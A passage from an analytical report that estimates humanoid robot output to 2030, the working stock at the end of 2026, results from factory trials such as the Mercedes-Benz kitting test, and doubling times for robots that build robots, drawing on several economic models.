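| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
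| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The last column is the second multiplier divided by the first. Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom.

FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Their output rose from almost nothing in artisan workshops to over two million a year. The row's growth rate of 32 percent a year is much too slow to produce that increase, so the row may describe all drones.

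It would be a mistake to apply the speed-up directly to humanoids. Their output has been doubling every six months, a multiplier of 4, which is already close to the wartime rate for American tanks. Speeding that up by 1.4 to 2.2 would give a multiplier of 5.6 to 8.8, higher than in any of the six cases. Denain and Rivière avoid this by assuming that growth first slows to a doubling every nine months, with output at about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Three years of faster growth then gives:

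200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million

They round this to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

The wartime growth rates may be a safer guide than the speed-ups, which depend heavily on how fast each industry was growing beforehand. Starting from the same 200,000, humanoid output would reach 1.4 million if it grew as fast as Soviet tank output, 4.4 million at the rate for American fighters and 18 million at the rate for American tanks. It is hard to narrow that range much further with only six cases.

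Some of the wartime experience should apply to robots. Car factories can switch to making a different complicated machine, and production can grow very fast for several years while customers keep buying. Industries that start from almost nothing can be slow to grow. Synthetic rubber took four years to build up, even with large amounts of government money, and makers of roller screws for humanoids are in a somewhat similar position.

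But governments at war can order companies to change what they make, and they don't need a tank to earn back what it cost. Robot makers would have to persuade car companies to give up profitable models, and their customers would expect the robots to last for years. On the other hand, robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors might spend more than a wartime government could.

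### What the world could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière's main estimate for a scenario with a sudden leap in ability at the end of 2027 is based on factories and parts rather than on history. It assumes that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion without help from the robots. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of production at full speed.

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Assessment | Main conditions |
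|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable | Gearbox output grows as suppliers already plan |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible | Gearbox makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time |
| Above 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Very fast growth in gearboxes, and probably simple hands |

The middle row would require 10 to 20 plants the size of the Texas one at the density above. A Western company that broke ground in January 2028 would open its plant in 2030 at the earliest and have little time to raise output before the end of that year. Most of the robots would therefore have to come from China or from converted car plants.

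Todd (2025) is far more optimistic in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He estimates that converting existing industry, especially car factories, could bring output to a billion robots a year within five years. He argues that this many robots would use a similar amount of material to the car industry. That seems about right by weight. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and at 1.5 tonnes each they weigh about twice as much as a billion 70 kg robots.

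But weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. If car plants make 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, the world's plants have about 900 million square feet. If they all switched to making humanoids, at 0.09 per square foot a year, they would make about 80 million a year. Making a billion a year in the same space would require more than 12 times as many per square foot, and over a thousand times today's output of precision gearboxes.

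### Growth since April 2026

Humanoid output has so far grown about as fast as the trend Denain and Rivière published in April. They started from 16,000 robots in 2025, and doubling every six months would bring 2026 output to 64,000. Counterpoint's figures suggest 54,000 to 64,000 for the year, which would mean doubling every six to seven months.

With either result, the scenario for 2027 is still achievable. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports third-quarter shipments equivalent to about 64,000 robots a year. To reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, shipments need to double only about every ten months.

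The industry hasn't had a demand shock, so this growth doesn't show how it would respond to one. Forecasters who don't assume a sudden leap in what robots can do expect far fewer than 1.5 million a year. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 for China in 2030, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange.

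## How many robots exist at the end of 2026

About 75,000 humanoids are probably in working order at the end of 2026, though the number could be anywhere from 60,000 to 115,000. Roughly three quarters of all humanoids ever made left the factory during 2026. Only about 5,000 seem to be used regularly for physical work.

### Adding up the humanoids

IDC counted 18,000 shipments in 2025, 508 percent more than the year before, according to CGTN. That implies about 3,000 in 2024. Denain and Rivière's estimate of a six-month doubling time would instead imply about 4,000 in 2024 and 1,000 in 2023. Shipments in earlier years were too few to change the total much.

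| Humanoids | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped by the end of 2024 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Shipped in 2025 | 13,000 | 16,000 | 18,000 |
| Shipped from January to September 2026 | 33,000 | 38,000 | 43,000 |
| Shipped in the last quarter of 2026 | 12,000 | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| **Total shipped** | **61,000** | **74,000** | **88,000** |
| Built by Tesla in 2026 for its own use | 8,000 | 12,000 | 17,000 |
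| PrimeBOT's small robots | – | – | 10,000 |
| **Total** | **69,000** | **86,000** | **115,000** |

The middle column uses Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and, as reported by Eastmoney, for the first nine months of 2026. For the first half of 2026, the low column uses Smart Analytics Global's count and the high column uses IDC's. Each of these two columns then scales Counterpoint's third-quarter count by the ratio of its own first-half count to Counterpoint's.

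The fourth-quarter figures are guesses. The middle column assumes shipments stayed at their third-quarter level. The low column assumes just enough shipments to meet Counterpoint's forecast of 50,000 for the year, and the high column assumes a rise of nearly 40 percent from the third quarter.

Even the high column leaves out some robots. If the Chinese industry alliance cited by ChinaTechNews is right about the first half of 2026, the total would rise by at least 5,000. Including UBTECH's 12,700 small humanoids from 2025 would raise it further. Unsold robots matter less, because the difference between robots built and robots sold or shipped at Unitree and AgiBot is fewer than 2,000.

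Some of the robots are no longer in use. Knuhtsen and colleagues assumed that a G1 working two shifts a day lasts two years. If that were true of every humanoid, nearly all those shipped before 2025 would have worn out. Most humanoids are used less than that, but a laboratory may stop using a working robot when a better model arrives. If a fifth of the surviving robots went out of use each year, about 63,000 of the 74,000 shipped would remain. The loss is only 15 percent because the average robot is so new. Subtracting the same 15 percent from the middle and low totals, with Tesla included, leaves about 73,000 and 59,000.

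Because the history is short, there is also little evidence on how long a humanoid lasts. If most of the robots shipped in 2026 fail within two years, manufacturers will have to supply tens of thousands of replacements in 2028 just to keep the stock the same size.

Adult-sized robots are a minority. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a press release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), puts 2025 sales of humanoids taller than 140 cm at about 7,000. Frost & Sullivan counted another 6,000 full-size robots in the first half of 2026, under a stricter definition. If UBTECH kept up its third-quarter rate and other makers held steady, the second half added about 11,000. The total is then about 24,000, or 36,000 with Tesla's robots. Tesla may therefore own a third of the world's adult-sized humanoids, but that share depends on a production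 rate from unnamed sources.

### Arms, robot dogs, drones and vacuum cleaners

Industrial arms outnumber humanoids by about 70 to one. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the working stock grew 9 percent in 2025, to five million. Factories installed more than 600,000 arms that year, but the stock rose by about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 old ones must have gone out of use. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. If another 190,000 arms went out of use, the stock would end the year near 5.5 million.

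China installed 354,000 robot arms in 2025, 59 percent of the world total. At that rate, Chinese factories take about 11 weeks to install as many arms as there are working humanoids in the world. The United States installed almost 38,500 arms in 2025, and Japan about 36,200.

| Kind of robot | Output or sales in 2025 | Doubling time of output | Estimated stock at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
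| Humanoids | 13,000–18,000 | 6 months | 60,000–115,000 |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 220,000–330,000 |
| Transport and logistics robots | 117,500 | – | Over 1 million |
| Industrial arms | Over 600,000 | 8 years | 5.5 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | – |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | About 120 million |

Denain and Rivière are the source for the doubling times and for the 2025 output of quadrupeds, drones and wheeled robots. The lower figure for the stock of quadrupeds assumes that output didn't grow in 2026, and the higher one assumes that the trend continued. Neither subtracts broken robots. The estimate for wheeled robots assumes that a vacuum cleaner lasts four years. Drones are the hardest to estimate because many military ones fly only once, so yearly output is a poor guide to how many exist.

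Warehouse drive units are low, wheeled machines that carry shelves or pallets. IFR counts them among transport and logistics robots, whose sales rose 21 percent in 2025. It counts only sales by companies that answered its survey and does not estimate the rest. Amazon, which builds its own drive units, announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Most of these robots do a single job, and they outnumber working humanoids by more than ten to one.

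Mobile manipulators are harder to count because researchers tend to list the two-armed ones as wheeled humanoids and may count the rest as logistics robots. DHL's and UPS's agreements cover a total of 1,400, which suggests that thousands exist worldwide, but that is little more than a guess.

The number of humanoids is growing far faster than the number of robot arms. Total humanoid shipments rose from about 20,000 at the end of 2025 to about 74,000 a year later, doubling every six months or slightly longer. The stock of arms would take eight years to double at its 2025 growth rate. IFR expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which implies a doubling time of about ten years.

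If humanoid shipments keep doubling every eight months, as they did in the middle of 2026, they will overtake arm installations around the end of 2028. Most forecasters expect a slower climb. IDC forecasts more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, which is still below IFR's figure for arms in 2029. Comparing unit counts also overstates the practical use of humanoids, because a factory installs an arm for a particular task, while a buyer may get a humanoid mainly to see what it can do.

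### The Mercedes-Benz trial

One of the few factory trials with a published success rate took place at Mercedes-Benz in 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids worked on running production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the right containers, a job called kitting. One AI model tracked the sequence, while Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced this second model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Without a remote operator, the robots succeeded 96 percent of the time.

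Google DeepMind has not published the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the robots' pace. It is also unclear what counts as one success. If 96 percent is the rate for single brackets, a robot would fill a container of ten correctly only 66 percent of the time, but if it is the rate for whole containers, the robot would get 99.6 percent of the brackets right.

If the 96 percent refers to single brackets and the robot places one every 20 seconds, it would make about seven mistakes an hour. A worker who needs a minute to notice and fix each one could look after eight robots at most, and only if two robots never failed at once. Some mistakes would take up much more than a minute, because a wrong bracket that reaches the line can stop production. Online commenters quoted in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) made much the same point about the remaining 4 percent.

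The trial is better evidence of how quickly a robot can learn a job. According to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model a lot and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. AgiBot needed about four months to set up its first workstation at Longcheer, though the two periods may not cover the same work.

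Kitting is also a fairly easy task for a robot, since brackets are rigid and the bins stay in one place. Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than those of an earlier model, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. Some of the results were still poor in absolute terms:

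| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

An employer would not hire a worker who failed to sweep the floor half the time. But the earlier model could not do the task at all, so a low score may be a poor guide to what robots will be able to do a year later. The published speeds compare models with each other, not with a person, so they don't show how much work a robot does in an hour.

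### Evidence from other workplaces

No maker has published figures for its robots' hours, speed, failures and human help all from the same site. The table lists the figures available for each deployment.

| Robot and site | Task | Time | Output or speed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Mercedes-Benz | Sorting brackets | – | – | 4% |
| Figure's previous model, BMW | Loading sheet metal for welding | Over 1,250 hours | 30,000 cars | – |
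| Digit, GXO | Carrying totes | June 2024 to November 2025 | About 280 totes a day | – |
| AgiBot G2, Longcheer | Loading and unloading tablets | Eight robots, six days without a break | The factory's normal pace | – |
| UBTECH Walker S2, several factories | Various | – | At most half a person's efficiency | – |

By Figure's numbers, its robots averaged one car every two and a half minutes if they loaded parts for all 30,000. That is a real production pace, and the robots kept it up for longer than a demonstration would need. The hours must include any time spent waiting for the next car, so the robots may have worked faster than this average.

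AgiBot's test totaled about 1,150 robot-hours, nearly as many as Figure's trial. A full-time employee works around 2,000 hours a year, so each company's best-documented trial amounts to less than one person's working year. That is too little to show how often a humanoid breaks down in its second or third year on the job.

The only figure that directly compares robots with human workers comes from UBTECH, which makes the Walker S2. It dates from January 2026, before most of the year's software improvements, so the robot may be faster now. But UBTECH had little reason to choose tasks the robot does badly for the comparison.

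The largest gap in the evidence is how much human supervision the robots need. IFR finds that most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. A robot that works at half a person's speed under a full-time operator uses two hours of human labour to do one hour's worth of work. Such a robot can still be useful if it keeps the operator away from heat or fumes, or if the operator is in a country with lower wages, but it doesn't add to the supply of labour.

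### How many humanoids do physical work

The makers' own numbers allow a rough count:

| Robots | Number | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, in Chinese factories | 1,000 | Company figure |
| UBTECH, full-size robots sold from January 2025 to June 2026 | 2,000 | Many are in pilots |
| Galbot, in shops, pharmacies and factories | 1,200 | Count may be out of date |
| Unitree, in industry | 250 | Covers 2025 only, most under remote control |
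| Makers outside China | 500 | Guess from Figure's and Agility's output |
| **Total** | **About 5,000** | |

That is about 7 percent of the working stock. The count excludes any robots Unitree and UBTECH have added since, but some of the UBTECH robots it includes may not be doing a job. It also excludes Tesla's robots, because the company mostly uses them for testing, training and data collection.

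A more generous estimate is that about 13,000 humanoids do productive work. It assumes that manufacturing and warehousing received 18 percent of all 74,000 humanoids shipped, the same share as in the first half of 2026, and that all of those robots are in productive use. This is probably too high, since Counterpoint's analyst still described most such deployments as pilots in December.

IFR describes its 7,000 adult-sized robots as intended for commercial and professional work other than research and entertainment. This describes the robots' purpose rather than their actual daily use, so the figure doesn't show that they are used much more widely. IFR itself says that humanoids lack a strong business case, particularly in industry.

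The count also leaves out most robots that greet visitors or lead tours. Some of them are worth what they cost, and they accounted for much of the growth in the third quarter, but they lift and carry very little. They also compete with cheap hospitality robots, many of which need neither arms nor legs. Hospitality robots, which mostly guide people, provide information or let someone attend by video, are already the second-largest group of professional service robots in IFR's survey.

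### The stock in human workers

A simple formula converts robots into the number of people who could do the same work:

worker equivalents = robots at work × speed relative to a person × shifts a day

The table applies it under two sets of assumptions. In the first, only the robots that seem to have jobs now are working, for one shift each. In the second, every working humanoid in the world has a job on two shifts. Both assume that the robots work at half of human speed, the most that UBTECH claimed.

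| Assumption | Robots at work | Shifts a day | Worker equivalents | Share of the manufacturing workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | 5,000 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.0008% |
| Every humanoid works | 75,000 | 2 | 75,000 | 0.02% |

The workforce estimate is based on the robot density in IFR (2026), which is 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide. With five million robots, that implies about 330 million employees. Some of these robots work outside manufacturing, so the true figure on IFR's definition is slightly lower. A definition that included more small workshops would give a larger workforce and make the humanoids' share even smaller.

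The figure of 2,500 does not subtract the people who look after the robots. One supervisor for every five robots would require 1,000 workers, leaving a net gain of 1,500. If a quarter of the robots also needed a full-time remote operator, the gain would fall to about 250. Humanoids may therefore have added almost nothing to the world's supply of physical labour by the end of 2026, even though some of them do useful work.

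The figure of 75,000 workers is an upper limit that current robots couldn't reach. More than half of them are shorter than most adults, and many have no working hands. A G1 can't work two shifts because it has to rest its motors after 15 minutes of carrying. If only the roughly 36,000 adult-sized robots worked, including Tesla's, they would do the work of about 36,000 people, or one for every 9,000 people in manufacturing.

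## What the stock and the costs imply for robots that build robots

According to *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, the number of robots might at first double in about a year if robots could do all the work of making more robots. At that pace, the 60,000 to 115,000 humanoids that exist at the end of 2026 would grow to a billion in 13 or 14 years. This result depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting number. The doubling time depends less on the price of a robot than on the factories, machine tools and materials needed to make it.

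### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar assume that physical technology stays as it is today, but that cheap AI can operate robots and other machines as well as skilled people can. One of their estimates compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, which is what they sold minus the materials and services they bought. If their factories made nothing except new factories and equipment, they could replace themselves in about two years. (The note misprints trillions as billions, and its summary table inverts the ratio of capital to value added, but the reasoning in the text is right.)

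Complex factories often take over a year to build, and the ratio excludes wages, which are roughly half the cost of making physical capital. Both would lengthen the real doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the labour cost, since robots would be cheaper than people. They also think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

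That last factor accounts for most of the difference between two years and one, and it has the least data behind it. Davidson and Hadshar start from a sixfold gain, assuming that AI could bring ordinary workers and firms up to the level of the best, and then reduce it because new factories take time. Running factories around the clock may also help less than expected. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, the researcher Damon Binder uses Census data to estimate that running every American plant day and night, with realistic maintenance, would make a fully automated economy grow about 40 percent faster.

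The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid could pay for its own construction:

payback time = cost of a robot ÷ value of its work per year

An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply that by three because a robot can work day and night, and by two because under AI direction it would match the most productive workers, which gives $240,000 a year. They estimate that a humanoid costs $100,000, so it would earn back its cost in five months. If that money bought a second robot, the number of robots would double in that time.

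### From five months to a year

A robot's $100,000 cost includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the maker spreads the cost of the building and machines over many years of output. Makers can no longer do this once robot production outgrows existing factories, because a robot population that doubles every year must also double its factory space every year. If makers normally spread the cost over ten years, recovering it in one makes that part of the robot's cost ten times as high.

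Davidson and Hadshar don't say how large that part is. If it is a tenth of the $100,000, the robot's cost rises to $190,000 and the payback time to nine and a half months. If it is a fifth, the cost is $280,000 and the payback time is 14 months.

Davidson and Hadshar also account for the difficulty of building factories quickly. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build. Doubling the robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, roughly 50 times as fast, which might be impossible at any price. They judge that neither problem matters much for a doubling time of two years, so they move their estimate to between one and two years.

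Finally, they suppose that half the cost of building a robot pays for human thinking, such as engineering and management, which AI would do almost for free. Halving the cost brings the estimate back to about a year or less. Half looks high for a maker like Unitree, whose production costs are 82 percent materials and already exclude research and management. Its suppliers also employ engineers, but probably not enough to account for half the cost.

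Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the one based on factories. In their note, they give the result as "about one year" in some places and "a few years" in another, but they consistently rule out months and decades.

### The payback time with 2026 costs

Bank of America estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid cost $35,000, and UBTECH's full-size robots sold for about $95,000 each in early 2026, so $35,000 and $100,000 are reasonable low and high costs. The productivity assumed in the original calculation is much further from that of current robots. Davidson and Hadshar assume a robot that works twice as fast as an average labourer, while UBTECH said in January that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a person.

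| Cost of a robot | Speed relative to an average worker | Shifts a day | Value of a year's work | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Double | 3 | $240,000 | 5 months |
| $35,000 | Double | 3 | $240,000 | Under 2 months |
| $35,000 | Half | 3 | $60,000 | 7 months |
| $100,000 | Half | 3 | $60,000 | 20 months |
| $35,000 | Half | 1 | $20,000 | 21 months |
| $100,000 | Half | 1 | $20,000 | 5 years |

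These figures leave out the corrections for new factories and haste, so even the slower ones are somewhat optimistic as doubling times.

Speed affects the payback time most, because its plausible range is wider than that of cost or hours. Halving the cost shortens the payback time as much as doubling the speed does. Going from half a person's speed to twice a person's speed divides the payback time by four, going from one shift to three divides it by three, and cutting the robot's cost from $100,000 to $35,000 divides it by slightly less than three. Speed and hours together can change the payback time by a factor of twelve, and both depend heavily on software and reliability.

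Supervision can cancel the gain. If each of three shifts has one supervisor for every five robots, and each supervisor earns $40,000 a year, supervision costs $24,000 per robot a year. The payback time then rises from 7 to 12 months for the cheaper robot and from 20 to 33 months for the more expensive one. If every robot needs its own remote operator on each shift, the operators cost $120,000 a year for work worth $60,000, and the robot never pays for itself.

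Robots also wear out, which the payback formula doesn't account for. Suppose a humanoid lasts two years, as Knuhtsen and colleagues assumed for a G1 on two shifts. If robots cost $100,000 each and worked three shifts at half a person's speed, a group of them could earn enough each year to buy 60 percent more robots, but 50 percent would wear out. The group would grow by 10 percent a year and double in about seven years. At $35,000 each, it would still double in less than a year. Durability therefore matters much more when robots are expensive.

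In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, argues that a robot can't be economical, however skilled, if it has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, thinks weak AI limits today's humanoids more than weak bodies do. The published trials are too short to settle the disagreement.

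### Counting the doublings

The number of doublings between a starting stock and a target is:

doublings = log₂(target ÷ starting stock)

| Starting stock | Robots | Doublings to 10 million | Doublings to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids doing physical work | 5,000 | 11.0 | 17.6 |
| Working humanoids, low estimate | 60,000 | 7.4 | 14.0 |
| Working humanoids, high estimate | 115,000 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
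| Ten times the low estimate | 600,000 | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| Industrial arms | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 7.5 |

A tenfold error in the starting stock changes the number of doublings needed to reach a billion robots by only 3.3. If the stock doubles every year, starting from 6,000 humanoids instead of 60,000 delays the billionth robot by a little over three years. Starting from 60,000 but doubling every two years instead of every year delays it by 14 years. Whether the starting count includes PrimeBOT's small robots or Tesla's unsold ones therefore barely affects the long-run result.

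Davidson and Hadshar used a starting figure of 100,000 robots in 2025, which they considered an upper limit. They added SoftBank's roughly 27,000 Pepper and 19,000 Nao robots, both from before the current boom, to the 53,000 social and companion robots shipped in 2022. Those shipments probably included some of the same Pepper and Nao robots. Their total is only coincidentally close to the number of modern humanoids at the end of 2026.

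The starting stock matters even less if people build the first few million robots. Total humanoid shipments have recently doubled about every six months with people doing nearly all the work. That is faster than Davidson and Hadshar expect from robots that build themselves, so robots building robots would add little until human-run production slowed. If human-run output reached the five to ten million a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030, robots might take over production with a stock of ten million, only 6.6 doublings short of a billion.

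Binder's simulation of the transition, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, has a similar result. The American economy goes from almost no robots to about 20 million by the fourth year after full automation becomes possible. Growing from 60,000 to 20 million would take more than eight doublings in four years. Growth can be that fast because existing factories make most of the early robots.

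The initial investment has an equally weak effect. In a simplified version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of GDP into the automated sector each year, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 percent, which is 1/130 as much.

Counting industrial arms removes 6.5 doublings from the total. It makes sense to include them when estimating how quickly robots could take over factory work, but not construction or repairs. Arms are stronger and more precise than humanoids, and Binder argues in the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a sufficiently capable AI could use the existing ones for many more tasks. Today an engineer has to plan every movement in advance, which can cost several times as much as the arm. A capable AI could work out the movements itself and deal with mistakes. But an arm bolted to the floor of a car plant can't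 lay cable or repair a pump in another building.

The larger uncertainty is whether today's humanoids should count as part of the starting stock of robots that can help build robots. Todd started his projection from about 10,000 humanoids a year at $100,000 each. A reader discussing the estimate asked whether all current robots might be too clumsy for key steps in making robots, so that reaching even 10,000 good enough ones a year could take a decade or more. In that case the useful starting stock is zero, and doubling would not increase it. The 5,000 humanoids that do physical work are some evidence against this, but they mostly carry, load and sort things.

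### Most of the labour is upstream

Final assembly takes little labour. Denain and Rivière's staffing estimate implies that each worker assembles 83 to 250 robots a year. Even the higher figure of 500,000 workers for ten million robots implies 20 robots per worker.

Robots could fill those jobs fairly easily if they could do the work. A humanoid that works three shifts at half a person's speed does the work of 1.5 people, so about 330,000 of them could replace the 500,000 workers. A network of factories making ten million humanoids a year would produce that many in 12 days.

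Making the parts takes far more labour than final assembly. At $35,000 per robot, parts for ten million humanoids would cost $350 billion. Roughly half of that would ultimately pay for labour, if the share Davidson and Hadshar use for physical capital applies to robot parts. That would employ 4.4 million people at $40,000 a year, or about 15 million at an assumed Chinese factory wage of 40 yuan an hour. Final assembly would then account for at most about a tenth of the labour in a humanoid, and probably much less.

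That count covers only the parts of the robots themselves. To keep doubling, robots would also have to make more gear-cutting machines, steel mills, power stations and mines. Binder calculated which industries would dominate an automated American economy that grew as fast as possible:

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
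| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |

Building the robots would be a minor industry, but the machinery industry would have to grow to 16 times its present share of the economy. The machinery industry includes the gear cutters and thread grinders that robot makers already depend on.

Only some of this work needs a robot body. Binder classified the tasks in these industries and found that AI could eliminate more than half of them or do them remotely. About a third need movement and dexterity. Half of that manual work is in factories, 32 percent is outdoors, and 18 percent is maintenance and repair, which is especially hard to automate because each breakdown is different.

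Assembling wire harnesses, a step in making a humanoid, is one of the hardest factory jobs to automate. People still do almost all of it by hand, because cables bend unpredictably and no machine can route a whole harness. The NEO robots in 1X's own factory do one of the easier jobs there, collecting gears and pulleys from bins, according to TechRadar's *They're building each other*.

*Toward deep automation* argues that assembling unique parts into specialised production machines is among the hardest work to automate, but also among the least important, because a factory rarely needs it. The work is rare if a factory runs unchanged for 20 years. But an economy that doubles every year has to install as much production machinery each year as it already has, so the work would no longer be rare.

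People could do some of the work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is slightly more than four doublings of the economy, which leaves a lot of time to automate the rest. This assumes workers can move to wherever the remaining tasks are. Lee is less confident, because the last 1 percent of the work is scattered among mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. He thinks an economy run by AI would still need tens of millions of people for a long time.

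### Payback in money and replication in matter

Even after a robot has earned $35,000, people or machines still have to mine the ore, cut the gears and grind the screws to make another. The robot's payback time does not measure how long that work takes.

The payback time of the $35,000 robot in the table rises from seven months at an American wage to two years at 40 yuan an hour, although the robot does the same work. Prices are also unreliable at large scale, because the $35,000 estimate assumes that makers can buy as many gearboxes as they want. If robots paid for themselves in seven months, buyers would soon bid up the price of the limited supply, and the payback time would grow without any more robots being built.

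Davidson and Hadshar's factory-based estimate partly avoids this problem because it covers all manufacturing, not just one product. But it leaves out mines, power stations and roads, and it counts a dollar of biscuits the same as a dollar of machine tools.

Binder replies by tracing what each industry needs from every other. The US government publishes input-output tables that record, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry uses and how fast they wear out. The entries are in dollars, but the categories are narrow enough that dollar values track physical quantities fairly closely. Binder uses these data to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made, a rate named after the mathematician John von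 Neumann.

Each row of the table adds an assumption to the one above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time, plants run as today | Doubling time, plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Labour by $30,000 robots and AI computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
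| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks if it works around the clock at $30 an hour. The economy it is part of takes about ten times as long to double, so the objection is right that the time a robot takes to pay for itself is a poor guide to how fast robots can replicate. But the physical calculation still gives a doubling time of one to three years. This is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate from factory capital, which is some evidence that they were right to trust the factory-capital method more.

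The price of the robots has little effect on this result. Suppose a plant has $2 million of buildings and machines and produces $2 million a year after paying for materials and wear. It also needs robots to do work that would otherwise cost $1 million a year in wages. In Binder's model, one $30,000 robot replaces four workers who each earn $70,000 a year, so the robots cost about $100,000 and the plant's output would cover the cost of a copy in 1.05 years. If the robots cost ten times as much, it would take 1.5 years. For the whole economy, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if both robots and AI computing cost ten times as much.

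For the same reason, cheaper robots can't speed up growth much. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as experience makes them easier to build. Unitree's costs have fallen by 7 to 17 percent with each doubling of sales. If the doubling time for robots fell by the same percentage with each doubling, 14 doublings would take between five and a half and nine years instead of 14 years. But in Binder's model, even free robots and computing would shorten the doubling time only from 1.2 to 1.1 years. Buildings, machine tools and power stations would also have to become easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower progress in those could hold back overall growth.

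Long construction times don't rule out fast growth. If a mine takes three years to open and the economy doubles every year, builders can start seven new mines for each existing one and have eight times the capacity when they finish. Growth is still slower, because a lot of steel and labour sits in unfinished mines. If new buildings took an average of two years to become productive, Binder's doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 17.

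The input-output tables are much less useful for assessing individual parts. Binder had no data on a robot industry, so he approximated one as 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. A shortage of precision gearboxes or imported thread grinders would not show up in those averages. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might be the main limit. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the capital to slow growth for long, but conceded that the calculation could miss a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

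Today's economy also differs greatly from the one in the calculation, because it makes plenty of food, films and houses but few machine tools. Power stations are expensive and the economy already uses a lot of them, so in Binder's simulation electricity output takes 2.4 to 4.3 years to double for the first time, and longer if construction delays are included. The second doubling takes about half as long. Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.
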